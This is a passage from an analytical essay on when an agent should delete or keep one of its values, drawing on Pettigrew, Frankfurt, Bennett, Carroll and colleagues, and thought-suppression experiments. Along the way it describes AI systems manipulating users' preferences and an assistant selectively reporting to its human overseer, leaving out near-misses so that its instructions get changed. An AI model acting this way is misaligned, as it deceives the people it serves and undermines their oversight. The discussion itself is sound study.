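Going by the parts can override the person's own way of deciding. In another of their examples, someone asks an AI to choose a destination for a holiday with their partner. The AI simulates years of the person's inner dialogue and concludes that the person is staying in the relationship only out of fear of living alone and would, on reflection, want to leave. It therefore books somewhere horrible to provoke a fight. Even if the AI has predicted those reflections correctly, the person asked for a holiday, and they may also care about how they settle their doubts.

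Giving the parts more computing power and letting them bargain may still favour the part that predicts best. Kulveit and Hadshar cite a theorem by Andrew Critch about players who share control of a machine. Under a Pareto-optimal policy, the machine tends over time to give priority to the player whose beliefs best predict what it observes. This could happen quickly. Suppose two parts start with equal weight, and after each observation the machine multiplies each part's weight by the probability that part had given to it. If one part gives 60 per cent to everything that happens and the other gives 50 per cent, the first has about 38 times the other's weight after 20 observations.

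A part whose values are easy to compute has more computing power left for prediction. The assistant can measure speed by counting minutes, but to judge caution it has to find out what a folder contains and whether another copy exists. Speed could therefore win the bargain simply because minutes are easy to count. Kulveit and Hadshar suspect that a market in computing power would have a similar effect, either giving easily computed values a larger share or creating pressure to simplify complex ones. If all the parts share one picture of the world, as the toy model assumes, no part predicts better than another, so Critch's result gives none of them an advantage. If the parts make their own forecasts, those that predict better could gain one.

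### Why each mistake is hard to see from inside

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how the verdict on changing someone's values can depend on which values are used to evaluate the change. An AI can show a man, Bob, conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or it can leave him alone, in which case he keeps or regains his ordinary views. The ordinary Bob rates being shown the theories at −100, while the conspiracy theorist rates it at +100. If the AI scores each step by the values Bob has at that step, showing him the theories for three steps totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so converting him is worthwhile. If it scores every step by his final values, converting him is worthwhile even over a single step.

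Scoring by Bob's initial values seems safer, since the AI then leaves Bob alone if he started out ordinary. But if he started out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one, and will convert him back if he ever recovers.

An agent that edits its own values can make either mistake. If it judges a removal by the values it has left, it will tend to approve the removal even when it should have kept the value, because it has lost its reason to object. If it judges a value by standards that include that value, it will tend to keep it even when it should remove it. For example, the assistant's reluctance to delete things without asking also applies to the line that tells it to ask.

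Wrongly keeping a value is easier to notice than wrongly removing one, however. An assistant that wrongly keeps its reluctance still wants to be quick, so every delay gives it a reason to reconsider. If it wrongly removes the reluctance, it can notice only the harms that its other values cover. It might notice that a ledger is missing, because it wants customers to be satisfied, but not that the record of who approved each deletion is gone. This favours keeping a doubtful value, unless someone designed the value to weaken the others, as a rival might by adding that complaints about delay are a sign of carelessness.

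A removed value may also come back. Goertzel (2026), in *Goals That Grow Back*, says that a system has a goal if its reasoning, memory and self-repair would rebuild the goal after someone deleted the explicit statement of it. A person's honesty, for example, exists partly in what they notice and in their memories of how lies have hurt them. An assistant with many memories of near-disasters might write itself a new line about asking. Goertzel thinks most present-day AI systems would not rebuild a deleted goal. He proposes testing this by damaging copies of an agent and timing their recovery, but had not yet run the experiments when he wrote. Regrowth wouldn't prove the value was sound, since a planted value that had spread through the assistant's memory could also grow back.

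The assistant might try to decide by predicting how it will feel afterwards. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2018) argues that "I'll be glad I did it" is always bad reasoning. He describes Deborah, who has a virus and is deciding whether to become pregnant now or in three months. A child conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, while waiting would remove the risk. Whichever child she has, she will love that child and be equally glad of her choice. Her later gladness therefore favours neither option, and she should decide based on her present preference for avoiding the cancer.

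Regret is an equally poor guide. In another of Pettigrew's cases, a cafeteria offers two menus. On the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. On the second, you take a pill that makes you hate both, though chocolate slightly less, and then you get the chocolate. The first menu is obviously better, even though you will wish you had the chocolate. Similarly, an assistant that still wishes it could work faster may have kept the right value.

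### Records, judges and weighted selves

Before deleting the line, the assistant could write down how bad it thinks a mistake would be. Goertzel proposes an unchangeable record of what a mind thought of its successor when it committed to the change. The record would keep the assistant from later misremembering the 90 as a 10, but it would not make the assistant care about the 90.

Making the record binding creates a different problem. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) objects that requiring people to follow their earlier plans exactly would make it irrational ever to form new preferences and act on them. He also sees no clear reason why "the dead hand of the past" should have so tight a grip. A record also does little to prevent wrongful honouring if the assistant writes it while under the influence of a planted value. A log of who added the line and when would be more useful,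 because it doesn't depend on what the assistant cares about.

The assistant could instead ask which values it would prefer to have. This relies on second-order desires, which are central to Harry Frankfurt's account of identification. Pettigrew replies that second-order desires often change along with first-order ones. For example, someone who prefers a life without children, and is content with that preference, may adopt a child and become equally content with preferring to be a parent.

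An outside judge, such as the colleague who will be back in the morning, could correct both biases, because the colleague's values don't change when the assistant edits its own. But the assistant can still influence the colleague. Carroll and colleagues suggest that language models trained on people's ratings of finished answers may learn to win raters over by flattering them or hiding information. An assistant that wanted the line removed could report the delays and leave out the near-misses.

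A more basic objection is that the judge's own values may be the wrong ones. A manager who cares only about turnaround times would approve the deletion without being manipulated. A judge also cannot tell from the form of a change whether it is an improvement. Carroll and colleagues show that a different story with the same mathematics as Bob's can make the AI's influence seem desirable.

Carroll and colleagues also consider a rule that doesn't rely on a single set of values. It permits an AI's policy only if the policy is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this standard. If the assistant followed such a rule, its reluctance could block any attempt to remove that reluctance, whether it was sound or planted. The paper compares eight ways of judging changes in preferences, including this one, and finds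 that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

Pettigrew's own solution is a compromise between selves. He treats a person as a group whose members are their past, present and future selves, and the present self decides on the group's behalf. It should use its own beliefs, because all the selves want accurate beliefs and the present ones should already take account of earlier evidence. But a self whose values the decision ignored would have a complaint, so the present self should choose the action *a* with the highest value of

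*V*(*a*) = Σₛ *P*(*s* | *a*) × Σᵢ *α*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *s*)

Here *P*(*s* | *a*) is the probability of state *s* if the agent does *a*, *U*ᵢ is the utility function of self *i* in that state, and *α*ᵢ is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1.

A value can have some influence even after the agent has lost it. Pettigrew imagines Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician but has recently come to care only about physics. Her earlier selves gave up time with friends to practise and study, and their work helped her win a university place. He argues that a self who has justly benefited from such sacrifices should give some weight to the preferences of the selves who made them. Similarly, if customers trust the assistant with their files because it spent a year asking first, perhaps it should give some weight to the reluctance it has removed.

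The result depends heavily on the weights, and Pettigrew finds almost no rational constraints on them. Suppose the chess agent wins 60 per cent of its games. Keeping its utility function scores 0.6 for both its present and its future self. If the agent would stop winning after replacing the function, the replacement scores 0 for the present self and 1 for the future self. With equal weights, the replacement scores 0.5 and the agent declines it. If the future self's weight is 0.7, the replacement scores 0.7 and the agent goes ahead, as the hedonistic agent would.

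Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves that share more of the present self's memories, beliefs and values. This would give less weight to a future self that no longer cares about chess, but also to one whose values have morally improved. Susanne Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines Fernanda, who must make a binding choice about a tenth of her retirement savings. Fernanda would now like to spend it on quirky portraits, but she knows that when she retires she will prefer to give it to charity. If she weights her selves by closeness, she should choose the portraits, although her later values seem better.

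The same weighting would protect a planted value that had become a large part of what the assistant cares about. Burri notes that Pettigrew's theory allows giving morally better values more weight. But the assistant would need to know which of its values was better before it could set the weights.

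## Philosophical cases for and against removing a desire

Philosophers have mostly studied the choice between values through cases. In each case, a real or fictional person has a desire that conflicts with something else they care about, and the reader judges whether they would do well to get rid of the desire. Readers can often agree on which value was better without a theory that explains why.

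### Frankfurt's ideal and the Rat Man

In *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (2005), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that merely having a desire gives a person no reason to act on it. He imagines a man who loves his son and suddenly feels an urge to kill him. On a common view, every desire supplies at least a weak reason, so the man has a weak reason to kill his son and much stronger reasons not to. Frankfurt finds this preposterous because the man, though his urge is real, doesn't really want his son dead and so has no reason at all to kill him.

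The man can honour the urge by identifying with it, which means accepting it as his own and giving it some place among his priorities, however low. Or he can try to remove it by treating it as external and giving it no place. Frankfurt accepts that this attempt may fail, and that a rejected desire can still overpower someone.

The man can also learn from the urge without giving it any weight. Frankfurt compares such urges to spasms in a limb, which may be symptoms of a hidden illness. An impulse to jump out of a window doesn't express what a person wants, but it may reveal something important about their unconscious.

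Frankfurt calls a person wholehearted when they have fully taken one side in a conflict between their desires. The losing desire may persist, but it now conflicts with the person rather than with another part of the person. Frankfurt compared becoming wholehearted to a body healing itself, and ambivalence to the disease.

J. David Velleman replies in "Identification and Identity" (2001), collected in *Self to Self* (2020), that Frankfurt's cure looks very much like a disease Freud described. Freud's patient, known as the Rat Man, both loved and hated his father. He would do something and then undo it, or think something and then contradict it.

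Freud blamed the illness on how the man dealt with his hatred. The man was conscious of most of his hostile thoughts and feelings, but he had disconnected the thoughts from the feelings. He often thought of harm coming to his father, but insisted that these were mere "trains of thought" and not wishes. He directed the anger that belonged with them at Freud and at himself. When he first told Freud the thought about the rats, he broke off to say that such ideas were entirely foreign to him.

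Velleman argues that by keeping his hatred of his father apart from his love, the Rat Man allowed both to survive unmixed, so they went on pulling him in opposite directions. Frankfurt's remedy for ambivalence is also to separate two competing desires and treat one as external to oneself. Velleman concludes that the Rat Man had already tried something close to this remedy, that it had made him ill, and that he should have accepted that he was hostile to his father as well as loving.

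Velleman's argument doesn't depend on Freud's theories about childhood sexuality. He points out that most people who love their parents also retain some deep anger towards them. Anger at someone we love becomes easier to manage once it mixes with our other feelings about them, but letting it mix is frightening. Velleman suspects that wholeheartedness appeals to people because they have this fear and would like to believe that their love is safe from their hatred.

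Luke Brunning's *Integration, Ambivalence, and Mental Conflict* (2015) quotes Frankfurt's 2002 reply. Frankfurt wrote that the Rat Man didn't need to hide his hostility from himself and could have worked on it in any way that helped. He needed only to stand decisively against the hatred and behind the love. Velleman had already granted that Frankfurt wasn't recommending repression, but he doubted that consciously rejecting the hatred would have been much healthier.

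The disagreement is about which part of the Rat Man's behaviour caused the harm. He both disowned his hatred and misdescribed it to himself, so we can't separate the effects of the two in his case. Velleman cites the psychologist Morris Eagle, who argues that keeping a feeling out of awareness is mainly a means of disowning it. If Eagle is right, disowning is more basic, but keeping the feeling out of awareness could still be what causes the harm. A man who can admit that he hates his father and say that he won't act on it can at least notice when he is about to act on it.

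Frankfurt's wording makes his position harder to defend. In the lectures he says that people respond to unacceptable desires by putting up "barriers of repression and inhibition", sometimes without being aware of it. *The Virtues of Ambivalence* (Davenport, 2015) defends Frankfurt against criticisms like Velleman's, but agrees that Frankfurt does not clearly distinguish wholeheartedness from repression.

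The Rat Man is also only one patient, and Freud, who was treating him, inferred the cause of the illness. Nobody observed what would have happened if the patient had accepted his hatred or openly rejected it. Psychologists can measure whether pushing a thought away tends to bring it back more strongly.

Brunning also notices that Frankfurt assumes the hatred was unwarranted. If a father has treated his son cruelly, the son's hatred may be an accurate response, and the son could lose sight of a good reason to keep his distance if he sides against it.

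### Living with both values

Frankfurt thought that ambivalence was irrational and self-defeating, because people who want incompatible things can't pursue either effectively. Brunning answers with an example from the philosopher Patricia Marino. A woman wants both to be a parent at home and to have a career outside it. No arrangement would give her everything she wants, but she can still set priorities and compromise, as she would if the two aims only happened to clash that year. Marino thinks she may even feel less regret than someone whose aims clash through bad luck, because she knows the loss was unavoidable.

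Brunning grants that this won't comfort everyone. He also thinks that ambivalence is harmful in itself when it reflects a wider failure to be moved to act by one's own desires. Reasoning seldom removes it. In most other cases, he argues, the harm comes from how people respond to their ambivalence, or from social pressure to hide it. A mother with mixed feelings about her child, for example, may suffer mostly from guilt about them.

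More than one response is possible. Gunnarsson (2014), in *In Defense of Ambivalence and Alienation*, discusses Joseph Pistone, an FBI agent who infiltrated the Mafia under the name Donnie Brasco. Gunnarsson imagines a Brasco who comes to value both police work and crime, and can't decide between them. He considers five things that Brasco could do:

| What Brasco does | What happens to the value that loses |
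|---|---|
| Chooses one life wholeheartedly | It no longer counts for him at all |
| Finds a compromise and embraces it wholeheartedly | Whatever the compromise leaves out no longer counts |
| Chooses one life, or a compromise, with regret | He still feels its absence as a loss |
| Lives both lives and stops comparing them | Neither loses, and each governs its own part of his life |
| Lives both lives and keeps trying to decide | Neither has lost yet |

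According to Gunnarsson, most recent defenders of ambivalence, including Velleman, defend only choosing one side and regretting the loss of the other. This comes close to honouring the value not chosen. Gunnarsson himself argues that living both lives while still trying to decide is sometimes the only way to be true to oneself. In his example, Brasco could be a criminal in New York at weekends and a policeman in Berlin during the week.

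Gunnarsson deliberately leaves aside whether this would be moral, and the omission matters. Suppose Brasco enjoyed crime partly because he enjoyed hurting people. If he gives up crime and still counts the lost cruelty as a real loss, he is honouring something he would be better off without. Frankfurt's advice to give such a desire no place at all seems right here.

Other philosophers defend ambivalence as a response to what matters. Coates, in *In Praise of Ambivalence*, argues that people who are good at recognising reasons often become ambivalent, because there are often good reasons on both sides. Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, likewise defend leaving some inconsistent desires unresolved. Lippitt (2015), in *Forgiveness and the Rat Man*, argues that an important kind of forgiveness is inherently ambivalent. For instance, a woman who forgives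 a friend for a betrayal may still be angry about it, and if she got rid of the anger she might no longer see that there was anything to forgive.

A person can also resolve a conflict the wrong way. Brunning describes how Macbeth hesitates to murder Duncan, his king, kinsman and guest. After Lady Macbeth mocks him, he announces that he is settled and goes to kill Duncan. He would have done better to stay undecided. Frankfurt calls the unity he admires "purely structural", so Macbeth can't use it to decide which desire to side with.

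Frankfurt also offered a reason for never giving up certain values. He thought a person's deepest concerns define who they are, so losing one ends the person they had been. His example is Agamemnon, who had to sacrifice either his daughter or his army's expedition to Troy. In Frankfurt's view, Agamemnon destroyed himself by choosing. Velleman replies that Agamemnon clearly survived the choice, since he later came home and was murdered by his wife.

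Velleman's reply matters because Frankfurt's argument could protect almost any deeply held value, good or bad. Velleman tells of a colleague whose fundamentalist Christian students felt that a class on same-sex marriage threatened their identities. On Frankfurt's view, they seem entitled to resist changing their minds to preserve themselves. Velleman thinks a change of mind would threaten only their picture of themselves, which they could rebuild. He allows that a threat to that picture justifies some resistance, though much less than a threat to their existence would.

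### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

In the cases so far, the person's considered view is roughly right about which desire does not belong. The Rat Man was right to value his love for his father, whatever he should have done about the hatred. In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) looks at people whose considered view is badly wrong. He examines how sympathy, by which he means every sort of fellow-feeling, relates to bad morality.

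In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery. As they near free territory, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him. He has learned from everyone around him that Jim is Miss Watson's property and that helping him is stealing from her. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two armed men looking for runaways stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, and Huck finds that he can't give Jim away. He says the man is white, then keeps them from checking by letting them believe the man is his father and has smallpox.

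Huck never concludes that slavery is wrong. He thinks he has done wrong out of weakness. He also reasons that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, so he decides to stop bothering about right and wrong and do whatever is handiest.

If Huck could have edited his own values that afternoon, he would probably have removed his sympathy for Jim, and Jim would have gone back to slavery. Huck could state the principles of what he called his conscience, and his whole society supported them, even though they were harmful. He had no argument for his sympathy, and it kept stopping him from doing what he thought was right, so he regarded it as an intruder when it was in fact the sound value.

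Frankfurt could object that identifying with a value isn't the same as believing it is morally right. He denied that morality must always come first and thought love gives people their final ends. Huck could therefore have sided wholeheartedly with his affection for Jim. That would have been the right choice, but a Huck who sided wholeheartedly with his conscience would have been just as unified.

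Bennett's second figure, Heinrich Himmler, organised the murder of millions of Jews and others as head of the SS. Bennett treats him as someone who felt some sympathy and thought it his duty to overcome it. Himmler told his officers that they had seen heaps of corpses and had still remained decent. Unlike Huck, he followed his principles over his sympathy. A system that deleted any feeling that interfered with its stated principles would resolve every such conflict as Himmler did.

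Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century Calvinist theologian, preached that God rightly torments sinners for ever and that the saved will rejoice when they see it. Although Edwards killed nobody, Bennett judges his morality to be even worse than Himmler's, and finds little sign that sympathy ever made him uneasy about it. Edwards's writings don't show whether he felt no sympathy for the damned or had learned to ignore it. Either way, he seems to have had nothing left that would make him doubt the doctrine, and an agent that had removed its sympathy would be in the same position.

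Bennett doesn't think sympathy should always override principle. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975) quotes him as saying that sympathy can also conflict with good moralities "like yours and mine". For example, a mother may have to hand her screaming child to a doctor even though all her feelings are against letting go. Bennett recommends keeping both sympathy and principles, so that people check their principles against their sympathies and can rely on their principles when sympathy fails them.

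On Bennett's account, Huck's sympathy was still a feeling that happened to oppose a bad principle, and Huck acted against reason when he followed it. Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgement, and in 1999 Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder described Huck as a case of inverse akrasia, in which someone does the right thing while believing it to be wrong. Unlike Bennett, Arpaly argues that Huck acts for a moral reason. She says that after weeks on the raft with Jim, Huck has come to see him as a person much like himself, and that he acts on this even though he can't put it into words.

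Philosophers disagree about whether Huck then deserves praise. James Montmarquet argues that Huck doesn't, because he lacks the belief that he ought to help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects this argument. Others doubt that a careful reading of the novel supports either Bennett or Arpaly.

Removing Huck's sympathy would be a mistake on either account. On Bennett's, he would lose a useful counterweight to a bad principle, and on Arpaly's he would also lose his awareness of a fact about Jim that his principles leave out. If Arpaly is right, the sympathy has the kind of hidden function that an agent can't find by examining its arguments for a value. Huck had no arguments for his sympathy, but it was still the best evidence available to him.

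### Values with a suspect origin

Huck could have used the origins of his values to discredit either his conscience or his sympathy, since both had causes outside him. A modern reader might tell him to question his conscience because it came from a society that owned slaves and benefited when children believed what he believed. In the novel, Huck instead uses his upbringing against his sympathy. He decides that he couldn't turn Jim in because nobody had started him off right when he was little.

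The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), studied preferences that adapt to what a person can get. In the fable that gives the book its title, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster objects to how this change happens. The fox doesn't choose or notice it, and it occurs only because it makes failure less frustrating. Deliberately learning to want what one can have is different, and may be wise.

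One test based on Elster's distinction is to bring the grapes within reach. If the fox then wants them, its dislike was probably only an adaptation. If it has tasted plenty of grapes and still doesn't want them, its dislike probably came from learning. The test can fail when a preference has become entrenched, as it may for someone who gave up hope of an education forty years ago.

Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) relies less on how a preference formed. In her account, a development worker has grounds to question a preference if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for that flourishing, and would probably change in better ones. A preference with a bad origin therefore doesn't qualify unless it is also bad for the person who has it.

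Khader also warns against mistaking a reasonable bargain for a damaged value. Suppose a woman eats less so that her husband and sons can eat more. She may care about her own health and still judge that she needs to keep her family's goodwill. Removing her concern for that goodwill would give her no more food and might leave her with fewer people to rely on.

Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a more comfortable kind of outside influence. One of his relatives went on holiday in Europe with two friends who wore step counters. The friends turned down the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goals. Nguyen guesses they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

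Nguyen calls this value capture. It happens when someone whose values are rich, or still forming, encounters a simplified version of them, often a number published by an institution. That version then comes to dominate their decisions without being adapted to their own values. He cites research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on American law school rankings. Before the rankings appeared, applicants often had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be, but afterwards most seemed simply to want the best-ranked school that would take them.

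Nguyen doesn't think value capture is bad because the values come from outside. A friend taught him to love jazz, and he sees nothing wrong with that, because he then worked out for himself what he liked about it. He once tried to explain the harm of value capture as a violation of autonomy, but gave up that argument after reading feminist philosophers on how much even autonomous people take from others. People also often consent to value capture, as when they buy a step counter to push themselves to walk more.

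Nguyen's present explanation is about how well a value fits the person who holds it. People adjust their values by living with them and noticing whether they are interested or bored, happy or miserable. When Nguyen began rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He began to enjoy himself after he started looking for elegant climbs that he could do with control. An institution's metric doesn't allow this kind of adjustment because it has to mean the same thing for everybody, just as someone wearing a step counter can't change what it counts.

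Nguyen's climbing suggests an alternative to deleting a captured value. He kept climbing but changed his aim. John and Shelley could go on counting steps and ask every few months whether it was making them healthier or happier. The count would then serve their other values, and they could drop it if it stopped helping. But they would have to notice that something was wrong, and Nguyen points out that a captured person can be wholehearted, energetic and fully identified with what they do. Some patients similarly identify with a value that is part of their illness.

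Of all the ways a person can acquire a value, manipulation seems to give the best reason to remove it. In a well-known case from Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Ann is a philosopher who works very long hours because she has come to care about philosophy more than anything else. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things too. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy and, on reflection, is entirely happy about it.

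Frankfurt has trouble explaining what is wrong with Beth's new devotion because he holds that what counts is a person's present effort to define and manage themselves, "not the story of how we came to be in the situation". Mele concludes that history matters, and that Ann governs herself while Beth doesn't. That seems right, but it doesn't show that Beth's love of philosophy is a bad value, since Ann has the same value and nobody thinks she should remove it.

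Much of the wrong the dean did to Beth was taking away her other values without her consent. Deleting her devotion to philosophy wouldn't bring those values back, and it might leave her caring about very little. She would do better to find out what she used to value, perhaps from friends or old letters, before deciding what to remove.

The assistant can calculate how much a suspect origin should count. Suppose nine in ten of the lines that engineers add to an assistant's instructions are sound. Rivals sometimes copy a real precaution to look convincing, so suppose one in five of the lines they plant are sound too. If the assistant thinks an engineer and a rival are equally likely to have written its line, *q* is 0.55. If it then learns that a rival wrote the line, it should lower *q* to 0.2.

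With the original losses of 90 for wrongful pruning and 10 for wrongful honouring, the threshold is 0.10, so the assistant should keep even a line it knows a rival planted. But the loss from wrongful honouring may now be higher, because a rival chooses a line for the damage it will do, whereas an engineer's outdated precaution wastes time by accident. If *L*ₕ is 60, the threshold rises to 0.40 and the assistant should delete the line. Here the line's origin changes the decision by changing both *q* and *L*ₕ.

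### Knowing the answer in advance

Bennett calls a morality bad if he deeply disapproves of its principles. He says he can't prove that his own principles are better, and relies on his readers to agree with him. Nearly all of them will, but Huck couldn't have relied on such agreement, because almost everyone he knew would have told him to turn Jim in.

Huck holds a principle that his community teaches and that he can state clearly, but he has a strong feeling against acting on it and no argument for the feeling. Without the names and the history, the same description fits the mother at the doctor's, and a man who sincerely believes in racial equality but is uneasy when his daughter marries someone of another race. Huck's feeling is right, the mother's is misleading, and the father's is prejudice. None of them could tell which case they were in just by noticing that a principle and a feeling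 conflicted.

The cases are useful for refuting general rules. Huck's case refutes the rule that an agent should remove any feeling it can't justify, and the father's refutes the rule that feelings should overrule principles. Beth's case shows that a value can come from manipulation and still be worth having. One convincing example, even an invented one, is enough to establish each of these points.

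But the cases don't show how often each kind of mistake happens, which an agent needs to know to estimate *q*. Philosophers choose examples because they are striking, so the number of sympathetic Hucks in the literature is weak evidence of how many there are in life. The murderous urge in Frankfurt's example and the Rat Man's hatred make opposite policies look sensible, partly because the urge is an impulse with no apparent cause, while the hatred is a lasting feeling about a real relationship. An agent that finds an unwelcome desire in itself may not know which of these the desire resembles.

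## Laboratory experiments on suppressing thoughts

Velleman's argument that a disowned feeling keeps its force rested on one patient. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested a simpler version of this claim by asking volunteers to keep a thought out of mind and measuring how often it comes back. These experiments provide much of the evidence for the common warning that whatever people push away will return more strongly.

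### The white bear

The psychologist Daniel Wegner based his best-known experiment on a story about the young Dostoyevsky, who supposedly challenged his brother not to think of a white bear. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987) gave the same challenge to 34 students. Each student sat alone and spoke every thought into a tape recorder. Half of them spent five minutes trying not to think of a white bear, ringing a bell whenever they failed, and then five minutes trying to think of one. The other half did the two tasks in reverse order.

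While trying not to think of the bear, students still mentioned it or rang the bell more than once a minute. Students who suppressed the thought first and then tried to think of the bear produced about 22 mentions and bell rings in five minutes, compared with about 16 for students who tried to think of it from the start. The students who had suppressed the thought first also rang the bell more and more often over the five minutes, while the ringing slowed in every other condition.

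An increase during suppression means that people have a thought more often while they are trying to avoid it. In these experiments, a rebound means that after they stop trying, they have the thought more often than a comparison group that didn't suppress it first. This differs slightly from the thought returning at or above its earlier strength.

Wegner's ironic process theory, published in 1994, explains how suppression could produce both effects. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, illustrate it with a dieter trying not to think about food. One mental process deliberately searches for something else to think about, such as a holiday. A second, automatic process keeps checking for thoughts of food so that the dieter can catch them. Because only the search takes much effort, it falters when the dieter is tired or has to remember a phone number.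 The checking continues, and thoughts of food come to mind more easily. The theory therefore predicts that unwanted thoughts will increase during suppression mainly when people are under mental load.

The rebound has several possible explanations. The automatic monitor may keep running after the search stops, or the distractions may become reminders. For example, someone trying not to think about the bear may focus on a light switch and come to associate it with the bear, so that seeing the switch later brings the bear to mind.

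Wegner and colleagues tested the second idea with another 49 students. They asked one group to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind. When these students later tried to think of the bear, they did so 21 times on average, compared with 34 times for students who had suppressed the thought without the Volkswagen and 15 for those who hadn't suppressed it first. This fits the explanation, since a single distraction creates fewer reminders. But the group that averaged 34 had also reported the most thoughts of the bear during suppression, and some of its members may have been more inclined to report them.

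A third explanation is Förster and Liberman's motivational inference model, which Niczyporuk (2025) describes in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*. In this model, people notice that a thought keeps returning despite their efforts to suppress it, infer that they must want to think it, and then think about it more once they are allowed to. If this is right, an agent that tried and failed to suppress a value might conclude that it cared about the value more than it did.

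### How large the rebound is

Abramowitz, Tolin and Street's 2001 meta-analysis of controlled studies found a small to moderate rebound. Its size varied with the kind of thought and how researchers measured the thought's frequency, but it was no larger in people with clinical diagnoses. According to *Emotion Regulation*, a textbook chapter, the analysis covered 28 studies, of which only 8 included clinical patients. The chapter's statement that suppression "inevitably" increases the unwanted thoughts goes well beyond those results.

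Purdon (2020), in *Thought Suppression*, observes that psychologists have come to accept the ironic increase as a fact, although the results are highly inconsistent and depend heavily on experimental artifacts. Wang and colleagues' 2020 meta-analysis shows this inconsistency across 31 studies that compared people suppressing a thought with people concentrating on it. The effect size *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, and a positive *d* means the suppressors had the thought more.

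| When researchers measured the thought | Comparisons | People | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| During suppression, without mental load | 35 | 1,537 | −1.38 |
| During suppression, with mental load | 7 | 355 | 0.34 |
| After suppression (the rebound) | 41 | 1,636 | 0.19 |

The first result is large but unsurprising, since it shows only that people think of something less when they are trying not to than when they are trying to. The second is more striking because, under load, the thought was more active in people trying to avoid it than in people trying to keep it in mind.

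Load may not be the whole explanation. Of the seven comparisons under load, the five that measured thoughts indirectly, for instance by reaction times, all found an increase, while the two that relied on people's own reports both found a decrease. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may under-report thoughts they know they are supposed to avoid. The one comparison that used an indirect measure without load also found an increase, so the method of measurement may matter as much as the load.

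A rebound of 0.19 is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had suppressed the thought would have it more often about 55 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. In 19 of the 41 comparisons, people who had suppressed the thought had it less often. Small studies are also more likely to be published if they find large effects, and correcting for this bias lowered the estimated rebound to −0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues warn that the correction is unreliable when results vary this much, so they don't conclude that there is no rebound.

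The design of the experiments limits the finding further. In the studies that Wang and colleagues combined, researchers measured the rebound while both groups were trying to think of the target. A thought that comes readily when someone tries to think of it is less troubling than one that returns against their will. Researchers have also mostly measured the rebound for a period only as long as the suppression, and nobody knows whether it continues beyond about ten minutes.

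One much longer study in the meta-analysis, by Trinder and Salkovskis (1994), had people suppress their own intrusive thoughts for four days outside the laboratory. It found a large increase in those thoughts during suppression (*d* = 1.67). The study had only 32 participants, but its result is so far from the average that five-minute white bear experiments may be a poor guide to what happens over days.

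### Stopping a memory at its cue

A second line of research has reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In the think/no-think procedure, people first learn pairs of words. They then see the first word from some of the pairs, and for each one they must either recall the second word or stop it from coming to mind. Finally, they take a memory test on all the pairs, including those left out of the middle stage. People are worse at remembering the words they stopped than the words from the left-out pairs, even when researchers pay them for every correct answer.

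To avoid thinking of a white bear for five minutes, people have to remember what they are avoiding and keep checking for it. In the think/no-think task, they try to stop a memory for a few seconds when its cue appears, and can then forget about the task until the next cue. The think/no-think instructions also never name the word to avoid. Anderson and Huddleston consider naming the banned thought the most serious flaw in the white-bear task. Niczyporuk only partly agrees, because people in everyday life usually know exactly which thought they want to avoid. People in think/no-think experiments can also push out a word that has already come to mind.

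Brain imaging suggests that the forgetting may occur because the prefrontal cortex reduces activity in the hippocampus, which retrieves memories, to below its resting level. This could weaken the memory itself or only its link to the original cue. Researchers try to tell which by testing people with a new cue, such as "insect" and the letter *r* for the word "roach". They usually find forgetting with new cues too, which suggests that the memory itself is weaker, but this effect is less robust than forgetting with the original cue.

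In *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, Mamat and Anderson (2023) tried the method on people's own fears during the COVID-19 pandemic. They recruited 120 adults from 16 countries. Each participant listed 20 feared future events, along with neutral and hopeful ones, and chose a cue word for every event. Someone afraid of losing a parent might have chosen "hospital". Over three days of online training, 61 participants practised suppressing some of their fears and 59 practised suppressing neutral events. On each trial they saw a cue for four seconds, recognised the event it stood for, and then stopped any thought or image of it. They did this 36 times for each event.

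The fears didn't rebound. Immediately after training, participants remembered fewer details of suppressed events than of events they had left alone, and the suppressed events had become less vivid and less upsetting. Only one of the 120 participants recalled more details of the suppressed events than before. Of the 61 who suppressed fears, 6 found them more vivid afterwards, but 5 also reported this for fears they hadn't suppressed. Vividness fell more for people who began with more intense fears. The group that suppressed fears improved more on a combined measure of mental health than the group that suppressed neutral events, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

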